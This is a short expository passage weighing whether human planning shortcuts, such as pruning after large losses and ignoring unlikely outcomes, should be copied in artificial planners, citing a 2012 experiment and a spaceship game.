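Human brains plan well enough with limited time and memory, so shortcuts that have lasted under those limits may be worth copying in machines. Two findings give this some support. Pruning at large losses did not worsen the results of one group in the 2012 experiment, and ignoring unlikely outcomes in the spaceship game cut the search by seven-eighths with little or no harm to the results.

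How well pruning at large losses works depends on the problem. In some of the networks Brinkmann and colleagues used, it raises the expected score, while in others it lowers it. Huys and colleagues identified the habit as a reflex because people kept doing it even when it lost them money. Their experiment is therefore poor support for adopting a pruning rule, unless the aim is to reproduce human mistakes.

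A model of human planning should prune where people prune, and active inference began as a theory of how brains work. For modelling people, the evidence favours a stopping rate that rises after losses rather than a fixed threshold of 1/16. The trade-off is different for an artificial planner that has to choose well. The largest tree in the 2012 game has 256 sequences, which a computer can search completely in a fraction of a second, so a program that copied the volunteers would give up reward and save almost no computing time.
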